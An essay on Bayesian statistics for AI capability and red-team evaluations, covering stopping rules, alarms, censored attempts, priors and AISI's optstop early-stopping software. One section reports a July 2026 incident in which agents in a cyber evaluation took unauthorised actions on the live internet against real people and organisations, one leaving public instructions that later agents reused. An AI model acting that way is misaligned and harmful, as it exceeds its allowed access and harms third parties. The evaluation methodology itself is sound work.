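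*Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (Kristensen and Parner, 2025) analyses a trial that stops halfway if the average result exceeds a threshold. When the threshold is unrelated to the effect size, the posterior is the usual one. When the prior links the threshold to the effect size, the posterior mean can include a correction that closely resembles a frequentist correction for bias. There is little reason to expect such a link if a lab took its capability threshold from a general policy, but there might be if the lab chose the threshold after informal trials of the same model.

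In the remaining case, testers stop because of something they saw but did not score. Lindsey (1997), in *Stopping rules and the likelihood function*, requires that the reason for stopping depend only on data the experimenter observed and reported. He relates this requirement to the condition under which statisticians can ignore the process that made some data go missing. An experimenter who deliberately leaves out a result violates the requirement, and so does a lab that stops because of an alarm and reports only the scores.

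### An alarm on the tenth attempt

Suppose again that 20% of models are dangerous, and that dangerous models succeed on 10% of attempts and safe ones on 1%. A lab runs a model ten times without a success. A security monitor raises an alarm on the tenth attempt, so the lab halts the test. On each attempt, the monitor has a 5% chance of raising an alarm if the model is dangerous and a 0.5% chance if it is safe. Within each group, dangerous or safe, alarms are unrelated to scores.

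If the lab ignores the alarm, the ten failures lower the odds of danger from 0.25 to 0.096, which is a probability of 8.8%.

To include the alarm, the lab also needs the probability of nine quiet attempts followed by an alarm. This is 0.95⁹ × 0.05, or 0.0315, for a dangerous model and 0.995⁹ × 0.005, or 0.0048, for a safe one. The alarm record is therefore 6.6 times as probable if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. Multiplying the odds by 6.6 gives odds of 0.64, or a probability of 38.9%.

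The following table shows the expected results if the lab ran 100,000 models ten times each and noted the alarms without stopping for them:

| | Dangerous models | Safe models | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 20,000 | 80,000 | 20.0% |
| No success in ten attempts | 6,974 | 72,351 | 8.8% |
| No success, first alarm on the tenth attempt | 220 | 346 | 38.9% |
| No success, no alarm | 4,175 | 68,813 | 5.7% |

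The 8.8% estimate is correct for someone who knows only that the model failed ten times. It averages over models that set off alarms and models that did not, and the lab knows which kind it has. The absence of an alarm is also evidence, so a lab whose monitor raised no alarm in all ten attempts should lower its estimate to 5.7%. A lab that considers its monitor only when it raises an alarm will overestimate the danger on average.

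An alarm can also reverse a verdict. In the earlier design, the lab clears a model after 17 straight failures, when the probability of danger is 4.7%. If the monitor raises its first alarm on the 17th attempt, the probability is 19%, and the lab should not clear the model.

### The cyber tests of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, halted an evaluation because of a security alert. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge that tested seven models on two simulated networks. On 28 July, AISI's monitoring flagged unusual data transfers out of a test system, and within an hour staff had ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines. AISI found that in ten runs, agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations.

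According to OpenAI, which had a model in the evaluation, the agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final "flag", a piece of data that proves success. The alert came from network traffic, so a list of which agents had retrieved the flag would not show why the evaluation was halted.

It is unclear whether the halt should raise or lower an estimate of how often the model responsible, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, solves the challenge. An alert suggests a low success rate if agents exceed their limits mainly when they are stuck, but a high one if exceeding those limits takes the same skills as the challenge. AISI's evidence is mixed. In some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, and AISI thinks near-impossible tasks encourage this kind of behaviour. But agents also behaved this way in some runs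 where they had the instructions they needed.

The halt also ended any runs in progress by models that had nothing to do with the alert. It provides essentially no evidence about what those models can do.

After the halt, AISI reviewed all the runs and found unauthorised actions in nine of the 43 with Mythos 5, one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the other 44. The halt adds little evidence beyond these findings, because AISI has now documented the conduct that triggered the alert. However, the findings mainly concern how readily the models exceed their limits rather than how often they solve the challenge.

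The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public instructions for reusing accounts and other material it had created, and later agents used them. A likelihood of θˢ(1 − θ)ᶠ would be wrong for such runs even if nothing had interrupted them. Suppose three of ten runs succeed, but two of the successes rely on material left by the first. With a uniform prior, counting all ten runs gives an average success rate of 33%. Counting only the eight runs that started afresh gives 20%, which is the better estimate for an agent working alone. The misconfigured prompts cause a similar problem, because they made the task harder in some runs than in others.

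To infer capability from an alert, testers would need to know how often strong and weak models cause one under the same conditions. They could find out by safely repeating the test with several models and comparing how often each one causes an alert with how often it solves the challenge. Knowing why a model misbehaved would also help. In October, AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on why Mythos 5 attempted the most serious of the unauthorised actions.

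### Attempts cut short by limits and crashes

A single attempt can also end before its outcome is known. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) uses T for the time when the agent would succeed and C for the time when the tester would cut it off. The tester observes only the smaller of the two, so if the cut-off comes first, the tester learns only that T is greater than C.

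Whether the reason for stopping matters depends on what the lab wants to estimate. If the lab defines the success rate as the probability of success within four hours, an attempt that runs out of time is an ordinary failure and no information is missing. *Morpheus.AI* (2026), which tests agents on building simulations of living tissue, follows this approach. It gave each agent four hours and counted running out of time or producing an invalid file as an outcome. If the infrastructure failed, the researchers restarted the attempt with an empty workspace and the full four hours.

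If a lab instead wants to know what a model could do with more time, it has to use the probability that the model has not succeeded *yet*, which is higher than the probability that it never will. Suppose the success rates of 10% and 1% in the alarm example describe unlimited attempts, and half of all successes would come after the time limit. The chance that an attempt reaches the limit without success is then 95% for a dangerous model and 99.5% for a safe one. If the model runs out of time on all ten attempts and there is no alarm, the probability of danger is 13.6%. A lab that treated these timeouts as completed failures would report 8.8%.

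Berger and Wolpert give conditions under which the lab can do this calculation without knowing how the cut-off times were chosen. The cut-off time must be independent of the time the model needs, and the way it was chosen must carry no information about the success rate. A limit fixed in advance satisfies both conditions. They are not both met when an engineer ends attempts that look hopeless or too dangerous to continue.

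A limit that no attempt reaches has no effect on the estimate. Berger and Wolpert illustrate this with a story from the statistician John Pratt. An experimenter takes 25 readings, all between 72 and 99, with an instrument that reads up to 100. A frequentist statistician analyses them, but insists on a new analysis after learning that the backup instrument for higher readings was broken. The experimenter objects that he never needed the backup, and Berger and Wolpert agree with him. In the *Morpheus.AI* tests, none of the 375 attempts by the smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, reached the four-hour limit, so a Bayesian could ignore the limit when estimating that model's success rate. The larger GPT-6.1 Sol reached it in four of 225 attempts.

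*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls harmless censoring *administrative*. A limit on the number of steps qualifies if the testing software sets it in advance and applies it regardless of the agent's behaviour. The paper excludes attempts that end because the software cannot read the model's output, since the model caused them to end. A capability test cannot simply discard these attempts. They count as failures if producing readable output is part of the task. Otherwise, a better interface might reveal successes that the formatting errors hid.

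Limits can account for most of a model's failures. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), the model nemotron-3-ultra attempted each of 30 problems 18 times under various limits on steps and output length. It failed 71 of the 540 attempts (13%), and 59 of those failures hit a limit. Among the attempts that finished, the failure rate was 2.5%. This figure is probably too favourable, because harder problems tend to take longer and so are more likely to hit a limit.

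Under one pair of limits, the model first solved 21 of the 30 problems, then 27 in each of two repeats. The repeats ran on a different computing cluster, which may have helped more attempts finish. Testers who had run each setting only once would have attributed much of this variation to the limits.

Raising the limit on an attempt does not always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) examined Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). One model hit the limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed, and another on 19%. A much higher limit barely improved the first model's success rate, so treating its cut-off attempts as failures made little difference. The testers could not have known this without trying a higher limit.

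Rerunning crashed attempts doesn't bias the estimate if crashes are equally likely whether or not the attempt would have succeeded. Suppose a model's success rate is 10% and 30% of attempts crash for unrelated reasons. If the lab reruns every crashed attempt until it finishes, about 10% will succeed. If it counts crashes as failures instead, it will report about 7%.

Rerunning crashed attempts and counting them as failures both underestimate the success rate if successful attempts put more strain on the system. Suppose the true success rate is 10%, and half of the attempts that would have succeeded crash, compared with 10% of the others. Rerunning then gives a success rate of 5.8%, and counting crashes as failures gives 5%. The *Morpheus.AI* policy of rerunning infrastructure failures is reasonable when the workspace failed before the agent started. It is more doubtful when a service quota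 ran out, which the policy also covers, because an agent that works longer may use more of the quota.

### Conditioning on the decision to stop

Some statisticians think that even a stop based entirely on recorded data should change the posterior. Flournoy and Tarima argued in 2023 that Bayesians who ignore interim decisions are neglecting part of what happened in the experiment. Caruso, Rosenberger and colleagues (2025), in *An information metric for comparing and assessing informative interim decisions*, extend their approach to trials with several stages. They split the usual likelihood into two factors:

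P(outcomes | θ) = P(decision | θ) × P(outcomes | decision, θ).

Their "conditional" posterior combines the original prior with only the second factor. They argue that the ordinary posterior is too optimistic when a trial stops early, because only strong results could have stopped it.

The difference can be large. In one of their examples, a trial stops after 12 patients if the average benefit exceeds 0.85, and the observed average is 1.00. The ordinary posterior mean is about 0.97, and the conditional one is about 0.11. The difference is smaller when the observed average is further from the threshold.

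The 17-attempt design shows a problem with the method. The lab clears a model only if it fails all 17 attempts, so once we know that the lab cleared a model, we know every score, whether the model is dangerous or safe. The second factor is therefore 1 for both kinds of model, and the conditional posterior stays at the prior of 20%. Yet only 4.7% of the models that the lab clears are dangerous. The method discards the evidence from the lab's decision to clear the model, a decision that is much more likely when the model is safe. Multiplying by the first factor puts that evidence back and restores the ordinary posterior.

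If a lab repeated the whole test on each model until it got 17 straight failures, and published only that final test, the conditional posterior would be right, because every model would eventually pass and a pass would provide no evidence about the model. The ordinary posterior is correct for a lab that runs the test once and reports everything.

Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Caruso and colleagues call any planned stop informative if it depends on data about the main outcome. They also mention an eye trial that stops unexpectedly because patients' vision is deteriorating, and that stop is informative in Berger and Wolpert's stricter sense. If the trial's main measurements do not capture the deterioration, the stop is evidence about the treatment, just as an alarm is evidence about a model.

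### Recording the trigger and modelling it

Berger and Wolpert think informative stopping is rare in practice, provided the data include everything the researchers observed. A capability tester who records only successes and failures does not meet that condition. The lab should also record when each attempt started and ended, whether it was completed, and whether the monitor raised an alarm. When someone halts the test, the lab should record what that person had seen. The trigger is then part of the data, and the lab can multiply the likelihood of the scores by the likelihood of the trigger, as in the alarm example.

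The second likelihood requires alarm rates for dangerous and safe models. Earlier evaluations and controlled replays can provide estimates, but these will often be rough, so the lab should show how much its conclusion depends on them. If the alarm rate for safe models stays at 0.5% per attempt, ten failures with the first alarm on the tenth attempt give the following results:

| Alarm rate per attempt for dangerous models | Probability that the model is dangerous |
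|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 0.5% | 8.8% |
| 1% | 15.6% |
| 5% | 38.9% |

At 0.5% the two kinds of model set off alarms equally often, so an alarm doesn't change the probability of danger. In the 0.1% row, dangerous models are better at avoiding detection, so an alarm lowers that probability. A lab that considers 0.5% and 5% equally likely can average the two likelihoods, which gives a 26.8% probability of danger.

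If the lab has no reasonable basis for choosing any of these rates, it can still publish the posterior from the scores alone. It should state that the figure uses only the scores and describe the alarm next to it, so that readers do not mistake 8.8% for the lab's overall estimate of the danger.

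## Priors that bring the stopping rule back in

Even when stopping is uninformative, the stopping rule can affect the posterior through the prior. The stopping probabilities, D, cancel out of Bayes' theorem, but the prior p(θ) remains. Two labs with the same data therefore agree only if they start from the same prior. If a lab derives its prior from the testing plan, or revises it after looking at the results, the plan or that revision affects the estimate.

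### A default prior that depends on the plan

A lab with no firm beliefs about a model may want to use a formula to set its prior, which statisticians call a *default* or *objective* prior. The best-known formula, from Harold Jeffreys, makes the prior proportional to the square root of the *Fisher information*, a measure of how much an experiment is likely to reveal about the unknown quantity.

The Fisher information is the average squared slope of the logarithm of the likelihood. For one attempt, the slope is 1/θ after a success and −1/(1 − θ) after a failure, so the average of its square is

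θ × 1/θ² + (1 − θ) × 1/(1 − θ)² = 1 ÷ [θ(1 − θ)].

Every attempt adds the same amount. If the number of attempts, N, depends on the results, the total is this amount times the average of N, as Sun and Berger (2008) explain in *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation*. Jeffreys' prior is then proportional to

√(E(N) ÷ [θ(1 − θ)]),

where E(N) is the average number of attempts when the success rate is θ.

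If a lab plans 30 attempts, the expected number of attempts, E(N), is 30 whatever the success rate, so it drops out of the formula and the prior is Beta(½, ½). If the lab continues until the first success, E(N) is 1/θ and the prior is proportional to 1 ÷ [θ√(1 − θ)]. The second prior gives much more weight to low success rates than the first, because a weak model would make the test longer and therefore more informative.

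Suppose again that a model fails 29 times and then succeeds. Three different plans could have produced this record:

| Plan | Posterior mean | Probability that the success rate is 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Run exactly 30 attempts | 4.8% | 9.9% |
| Stop at the first success, or after 30 attempts at the latest | 4.2% | 6.6% |
| Stop at the first success, however long it takes | 3.3% | 4.5% |

The last two plans differ only in what the lab would have done if attempt 30 had failed. Yet a lab that clears models when the probability in the last column falls below 5% would clear this model only under the last plan. The uniform prior gives 17.0% under all three plans.

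The prior for the last plan is also *improper*, meaning its total weight is infinite. One success is enough to produce a valid posterior. But if the lab unexpectedly loses access to the model after 20 straight failures, the weight near zero is still infinite, so the lab has no posterior to publish. A lab that never wrote down its stopping rule can't work out E(N). Even with a known rule, the calculation can be slow. Sun and Berger describe a method that may need thousands of simulations of the entire experiment for a single step.

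James Berger helped to develop these priors, although he also wrote the defence of the likelihood principle with Wolpert. The priors are attractive because they can give credible intervals with roughly the right frequentist coverage, as Sun and Berger show for large samples in a family of statistical models. Coverage depends on the plan, so a prior designed to give the right coverage has to depend on the plan too. In the example, the 4.5% for the lab that waited for a success is close to that lab's p-value of 4.7%.

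When the prior depends on the stopping rule, the analysis loses one of the main advantages that Bayesians claim over p-values. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) points out that Bayesians who use an objective prior because they have no beliefs of their own get results that depend on a researcher's unknown intentions.

A lab that likes Jeffreys' formula can avoid this by using Beta(½, ½) under every plan. All three plans then give a mean of 4.8%, but the lab can no longer claim good coverage when the sample size varies.

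### Where calibration survives

The prior can also cause problems even if it doesn't depend on the plan. The simulations in *Optional stopping* (Rouder, 2014), described earlier, drew each true effect from the prior used in the analysis, and the stated odds were right even when runs were stopped early.

De Heide and Grünwald call this *prior calibration*. They also test for *strong calibration*, which requires the stated odds to be right at each fixed value of an unknown quantity, not just on average over the prior. They sort default priors into three classes by how well the priors pass.

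*Type 0* priors are strongly calibrated even under optional stopping. They exist only for certain quantities that both hypotheses share and that the researcher does not care about, such as the standard deviation in the earlier t-test. The success rate in a capability test cannot have a type 0 prior because it is the quantity the lab wants to know.

*Type I* priors do not depend on the plan, but the researcher chose them partly for convenience. The uniform prior is usually of this type. De Heide and Grünwald give the example of testing a new fertiliser on wheat that grows to an average of one metre with the old fertiliser. Their prior for the effect was a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. When they drew the true effects from that curve, the stated odds were right with or without optional stopping. They then fixed the average height with the new fertiliser at 1.3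 metres. With ten observations per run, the stated odds were still roughly right. When they instead sampled until the odds reached ten to one or the run reached 25 observations, the stated odds at early stops were on average well above the true odds.

An earlier version of the article, *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2018), includes a simulation with yes-or-no data, which is closer to a capability test. The question was whether men and women support a party equally. In half of the runs 50% of each group did, and in the other half 45% of men and 55% of women did. The stated odds roughly matched the true ones with 100 people from each group, but not with optional stopping. A lab that compares the success rates of two models would face the same statistical problem.

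*Type II* priors depend on the design of the experiment, as Jeffreys' prior for a success rate does. With these priors, even prior calibration has no clear meaning, because nobody knows which prior to draw the true values from until the experiment has stopped. De Heide and Grünwald illustrate this with a popular default prior for regression, which changes with the doses of fertiliser tested so far. If a researcher plans 40 pots but looks at the results after 23, the prior for 23 pots and the prior for 40 give different answers. If she uses the prior for 40 and later adds more pots, that prior was wrong too.

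### The case for an honest prior

Defenders of optional stopping can reply that none of this affects a prior that somebody actually believes. A lab's belief about a model's success rate does not depend on how many attempts it plans to run, unless it chose the plan because of something it knew about the model. De Heide and Grünwald agree that such a prior gives the same posterior under every stopping rule, but they doubt that many people use one.

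De Heide and Grünwald test whether people believe a prior by asking whether they would bet on it, an idea they take from the Bayesian pioneer Bruno de Finetti. Under Beta(½, ½), a success rate within one percentage point of 0% or 100% is about ten times as probable as one within a point of 50%. Anyone who believes this prior should therefore accept a bet that wins 11 cents if the rate is near 0% or 100%, by that definition, and loses 100 cents if it is within a point of 50%. De Heide and Grünwald offered this bet to several Bayesians who were willing to use the prior, and most refused. The uniform prior is no easier to believe in capability testing, because a lab that believed it would bet at 99 to 1 that a new model succeeds on at least 1% of attempts at any task, however hard.

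Some priors that seem to depend on the sampling plan can be legitimate if people use them as their inventors intended. The default test in the voting example uses formulas by Erdoğan Gunel and James Dickey, who give a different prior for each plan. According to the 2018 version, Gunel and Dickey derived all of these priors from a single original belief. Learning the planned sample size may then also change the prior odds between the two hypotheses, and this change exactly offsets the change of formula, so the posterior stays the same. If someone starts at even odds under every plan, this offset is lost and the posterior can depend on the plan.

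In the forum thread *Optional stopping problems*, a contributor signing as E.J. replies to de Heide and Grünwald that the failures come from misspecified models, meaning that the assumptions behind the analysis don't match how the data arose. E.J. does not think the problem is big in practice and finds that objective priors usually give results close to those of plausible subjective ones.

The earlier example with two kinds of model supports E.J.'s diagnosis. The lab assumed dangerous models succeed on 10% of attempts. It cleared a model after 17 straight failures or, if it had extended the test, after one success in 42 attempts. Suppose dangerous models actually succeed on 3% of attempts. The lab still reports a 4.7% probability of danger for the shorter record and 4.8% for the longer one, but the true shares of dangerous models among those with each record are 15.0% and 24.5%.

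The longer record is more misleading, but the extension is not the cause. A lab that had planned 42 attempts from the start and got one success would have reported the same 4.8%, and 24.5% of its models with that record would have been dangerous. Optional stopping can still do harm by making misleading records more common. De Heide and Grünwald conclude that it makes inference "more brittle", meaning more sensitive to the choice of prior, even for people who believe their prior.

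### The weight of the prior after an early halt

E.J.'s other claim, that reasonable priors give similar results, depends on how much data there is. Suppose a lab wants to know whether a model's success rate is at least 1%, and the model never succeeds. The answer after 20 attempts is very different from the answer after 300:

| Prior | Before the test | After 20 failures | After 300 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
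| Uniform | 99% | 81% | 4.9% |
| Beta(½, ½) | 94% | 52% | 1.4% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 37% | 30% | 1.8% |

After 300 failures, the probability that the success rate is at least 1% is below 5% under all three priors. After 20 failures, it could be 81% or 30%, depending entirely on the prior.

If a lab with a uniform prior plans 300 attempts and halts after 20, it may still report 81%, but other people have little reason to accept that estimate.

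Beta(1, 99) has a mean of 1% and is what a uniform prior becomes after 98 failures. A lab that uses it as its prior is in effect adding 20 real failures to 98 assumed ones. This may be sensible if very similar models have almost always failed the task, but the lab should describe that evidence because it accounts for most of the result.

Priors matter even more when a lab halts at an early success. If the model succeeds on its first attempt and the lab stops there, the posterior mean is 67% with a uniform prior and 2% with a Beta(1, 99) prior.

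### How far clean attempts can move belief

People who disagree about the prior can still agree on how much the data should change their odds. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates this for red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful outputs. A success is a harmful output, and a clean attempt is one that produces none.

Suppose the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%. Each clean attempt multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. It takes 138 clean attempts to halve those odds and 458 to cut them to a tenth. Twenty clean attempts reduce them by only about 10%, so someone who began with a 50% probability of the higher rate would end at 47.5%.

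The number of clean attempts needed depends heavily on the two rates being compared. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it rises to 1,386 to halve the odds and 4,602 to cut them to a tenth. If they are 10% and 1%, as in the example with two kinds of model, 25 clean attempts are enough to cut the odds to a tenth. The largest of the eight existing test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough to halve the odds at the 0.1% level but not to cut them to a tenth. Kaur concludes that such suites can be informative about common harms but fall far short for very rare ones.

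A single harmful output can even be evidence for the lower of two possible rates. In 520 attempts, a rate of 1% would produce about five harmful outputs on average, and a rate of 0.5% between two and three. Seeing only one favours the lower rate by about seven to one. But that one output also proves that the model can produce it, so the result should not reassure a lab that worries about whether the model can do so at all.

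These figures assume independent attempts, and testers often write many prompts from one template. Kaur suggests dividing the number of attempts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 458 attempts are then worth about 135 independent ones and only roughly halve the odds. Kaur describes this as an approximation.

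Skilled testers can produce much stronger evidence than a long list of fixed prompts. Suppose a team of experts would get a harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds of danger fall to a ninth of what they were. The same drop would take about 436 clean attempts in the comparison of 1% with 0.5%. But the whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the experts try, because each prompt builds on the last. The lab also needs to know both percentages. It can estimate the 90% by running the same procedure on a model known to have the capability, but Kaur finds that labs almost never report the result.

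The prior determines how many clean attempts a lab needs before it can clear a model. Suppose "dangerous" means a 1% rate, "acceptable" means 0.5%, and the lab clears a model once the probability of danger is at most 5%. The lab needs 149 clean attempts if its prior probability of danger is 10%, 310 if it is 20%, and 585 if it is 50%.

### Fixing the prior before testing

A lab should not change its prior after an interim look. Suppose it starts with a 20% probability that the model is dangerous and has seen 150 clean attempts. The posterior is 10.5%, so the lab needs 160 more clean attempts to clear the model. If somebody now argues that 20% was too pessimistic and replaces it with 10%, the posterior becomes just under 5% and the lab can clear the model at once.

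If the clean attempts prompted that change, the lab has counted them twice, first in choosing the new prior and then in updating it. Explicitly counting all 150 attempts twice would have given almost the same result, 5.2%. Using a formula to set the prior from the test results, as the UK AI Security Institute's early-stopping software does, also departs from the principle, which requires a fixed prior.

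A lab should therefore write down its prior, and its reasons for it, before the first attempt. Kaur recommends registering the decision criteria in advance and reporting the prior odds and the relative seriousness of the two kinds of mistake. If the lab later learns something relevant from outside the test, such as a new result for a closely related model, it can publish a second posterior that includes this information. It should show the original alongside the second, so that readers can see how much of the change came from the test.

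One prior is rarely enough. Even de Finetti thought that people should regard their initial opinions as "only vaguely acceptable" and check what happens when they vary them. A *robust* Bayesian does this systematically by using a set of priors and looking for conclusions that hold under all of them. *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020) argues that uninformative stopping rules are irrelevant for robust Bayesians too. If halting or extending a test leaves the posterior unchanged under every prior in the set, it also leaves the range of posteriors unchanged. This holds only if the lab chooses the entire set before testing and derives none of the priors from the plan.

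The set should include a prior that the lab would bet on and at least one that is less favourable to the model, since a regulator may not share the lab's optimism. A lab could decide to rule out a success rate of 1% or higher only when the probability of such a rate is below 5% under all three priors in the table. If the model never succeeds, that takes 298 attempts. A lab that halts after 20 attempts without a success should publish the whole range of probabilities, from 30% to 81%.

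## How a government evaluator's early-stopping software relies on the principle

AISI released optstop, an open-source early-stopping package, in August 2026. It re-estimates a model's success rate during an evaluation and ends the testing once the estimate is precise enough. Its technical paper appeals to the stopping-rule principle, so the software is a practical test of how much the principle covers.

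*Optimal stopping*, AISI's short introduction to its optstop package, explains why AISI built it. Some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, and AISI has found that evaluations with a fixed budget can underestimate what new models can do as agents. Evaluators normally choose the number of attempts in advance, so they may use up attempts on a task whose result is already clear and have too few left for a harder one. With optstop, they can make fewer attempts at the clear tasks. The software doesn't control how long each attempt may run, so if a tight limit prevents a model from showing a capability, evaluators still have to use the saved tokens on longer attempts.

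### Two levels and two stopping criteria

An evaluator first sorts the tasks into groups, each usually consisting of one model's attempts at all the tasks in one benchmark. The evaluator then sets a maximum number of repeats per task, specifies whether the scores are pass-or-fail, rubric grades or continuous, and chooses how narrow the credible intervals must be. By default, these are 97% intervals with a target width of 0.05, or five percentage points.

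After each repeat of a task, optstop updates the interval for the model's success rate on that task. It skips the remaining repeats once the interval is narrower than the task-level target. At regular checkpoints, it also updates the interval for the average success rate across the group of tasks. When that interval is narrow enough, it stops testing the whole group, even if the model has never attempted some of the tasks.

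Some groups would need impractically many attempts to reach the target, so optstop has a fallback criterion, which Pilditch (2026) calls stabilisation in *Knowing When to Stop*. The software fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths and ends testing if the line is almost flat and isn't becoming steeper. Further attempts would still narrow the interval slowly, so AISI's explanation that at this point "the data has nothing more to tell us" is too strong. At its default settings, this criterion would not have ended any test in the main validation experiment. Pilditch therefore checked it on synthetic data, using a slope limit 100 times looser.

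Both criteria depend only on the recorded scores, so stopping is uninformative, as the cancellation requires. The package plugs into Inspect, AISI's evaluation framework. Inspect's log lists every sample that such a tool skipped, according to AISI's *Early Stopping*. But if staff halt a run because of a security alarm, they have to model the alarm separately.

### The hierarchical model

For pass-or-fail tasks, the group estimate comes from a *hierarchical model*, in which each task has its own success rate but the rates within a group are related. If θᵢ is the success rate on task i, then

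ln[θᵢ ÷ (1 − θᵢ)] = μ + σzᵢ.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, μ is the value for a typical task, σ measures how much the tasks differ, and zᵢ is the position of task i on a standard bell curve. The default prior for μ is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, centred on 0, which corresponds to a 50% success rate. The group estimate is the average of all the θᵢ.

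Because the tasks share μ and σ, results on one task also affect the estimates for the others, especially those with few repeats. This is useful under early stopping, which may give tasks with mixed results more repeats than tasks with clear results. The mixed tasks would then count too heavily in a raw success fraction.

AISI already used models of this kind in HiBayES, a package for analysing evaluation results after testing has finished. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The raw success fraction is 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The hierarchical estimate is about 66%, halfway between the success rates in the two domains.

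Luettgau and colleagues also warn against comparing a single number with a danger threshold. If the threshold is 25%, a score of 24.9% is hardly more reassuring than one of 25.1%, so they recommend basing the decision on probabilities. Evaluators can use HiBayES to interpret the results they have and optstop to determine when they have enough.

### How much of the software the principle covers

Pilditch cites Barnard, and Berger and Wolpert, for the claim that "Bayesian inferences are valid regardless of the rule governing when data collection ceased". This principle applies at the group level because the evaluator fixes the priors for μ and σ before testing and the stopping is uninformative.

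The task-level calculation is different. If p is the fraction of successes after n repeats, the prior is Beta(a, b), with

a = max(γp, ½), b = max(γ(1 − p), ½) and γ = 2e^(−n/10).

This prior depends on the results, so optstop counts an early run of failures twice. Pilditch acknowledges that this is "not a prior in the strict Bayesian sense" and that the principle strictly covers only the group level. In defence, Pilditch argues that the prior's influence fades as repeats accumulate.

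The formula supports this defence. From the 14th repeat onwards, γ is less than ½, so a and b are both ½ and the prior no longer depends on the data. Before then, the effect is small. After five straight failures, the estimated success rate is 7.4%, compared with 8.3% under a fixed Beta(½, ½) prior.

The data-dependent prior distorts the group estimate even less, because the group model starts from the raw counts and its own prior. The task-level intervals only determine which repeats to skip, so they act as an uninformative stopping rule. They may not cause any skipping. Ten straight failures leave a task-level interval about 25 points wide, so a five-point target can't stop a task early if the evaluator planned only ten repeats. However, an evaluator who publishes estimates for individual tasks can't justify them by the stopping-rule principle.

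### The safeguard for rare successes

When a model almost always fails, a narrow interval can be misleading. Suppose a lab uses the default target of 0.05 but a simpler model, with one success rate for all tasks and a uniform prior. After n failures and no successes, the posterior is Beta(1, n + 1), and the narrowest 97% interval runs from 0 to

1 − 0.03^(1/(n + 1)).

This upper end falls below 0.05 after 68 attempts. If the lab stops there, the posterior still gives a 50% probability that the success rate is 1% or more.

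To guard against this, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five whenever the estimated success rate is below 1%. The actual width must then be below 0.01, which takes 348 attempts without a success. By that point, the probability that the success rate is 1% or more has fallen to 3%. The safeguard makes a large difference for models that succeed once in 100 attempts, but much less for those that succeed once in 1,000:

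| True success rate | Chance of no success in 68 attempts | Chance of no success in 348 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 71% |
| 0.5% | 71% | 17% |
| 1% | 50% | 3% |
| 3% | 13% | Less than 0.01% |

A longer test also covers more of the tasks. Luettgau and colleagues ran four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, and found that on most tasks the models either always passed or always failed. Suppose a model can reliably solve one of the 200 tasks in a group, and it attempts each task once, in random order, before repeating any. If testing ends after 68 attempts, there is a 66% chance that the model has not tried the task it can solve. After 348 attempts, it has tried them all. The model's average success rate across the group is only 0.5%, but solving that one task may be the most important result of the evaluation if the task is dangerous enough.

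Whether the safeguard switches on depends on how the software estimates the success rate. In the example of 68 failures, the raw success fraction is 0%, which is below the 1% trigger. But the posterior mean is 1.4%, so if the software used it, the safeguard would stay off and the test would end at 68 attempts.

The safeguard also does little to make a small success rate precise. In the simplified calculation, a model that succeeds twice in 133 attempts has a raw success rate of 1.5%, so the safeguard is off and the lab stops. The interval, from 0.2% to 5.2%, meets the five-point target, but its top is almost 30 times its bottom.

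### Validation on public benchmarks

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, covering low, medium and high performance for each of the three kinds of score. The pass-or-fail settings used public benchmarks with older OpenAI models, which scored about 5%, 50% and 83%. The other six used a writing benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Pilditch varied the model's performance by limiting its output to 50, 500 or 5,000 tokens.

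Each setting had about 2,000 planned attempts, ten for each of 200 tasks. The tests ran in *shadow mode*, in which the model completes every planned attempt while the software records where it would have stopped. Each full run could then be compared with the same run cut off at that point.

Early stopping would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts, and 81% on average. It would have changed the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.006 on average and by at most 0.022.

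These changes are small for most purposes, but the evidence is weaker where success is rare. When Pilditch compared the full and truncated runs task by task, the change was clearly negligible in six settings and uncertain in three. One of those three was the pass-or-fail test with a score of about 5%, where the 94% interval for the change ran from −1.0 to +2.5 percentage points. In a pooled analysis of all nine settings, the average change was very close to zero, but nearly all the weight came from the writing tests because they had the narrowest intervals.

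Pilditch also replayed each setting with the tasks in 15 different orders. In all 90 replays with pass-or-fail or continuous scores, the interval at the stopping point contained the full-run estimate. This was an easy test to pass, because the intervals were about five points wide and early stopping typically moved the estimate by only about one point. With rubric grades, the savings were 57% to 92% in the original runs and about 96% in the replays, so the stopping point can depend heavily on task order. Evaluators should therefore randomise the order, which Inspect does not do by default.

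The lowest score in the main experiment was about 5%, so the safeguard never switched on. Pilditch tested it separately on synthetic data in which 0.65% of 2,000 attempts were successes. Without the safeguard, the test stopped after 120 attempts with an estimate of 2.7%. With it, the test stopped after 910 attempts with an estimate of 0.8%.

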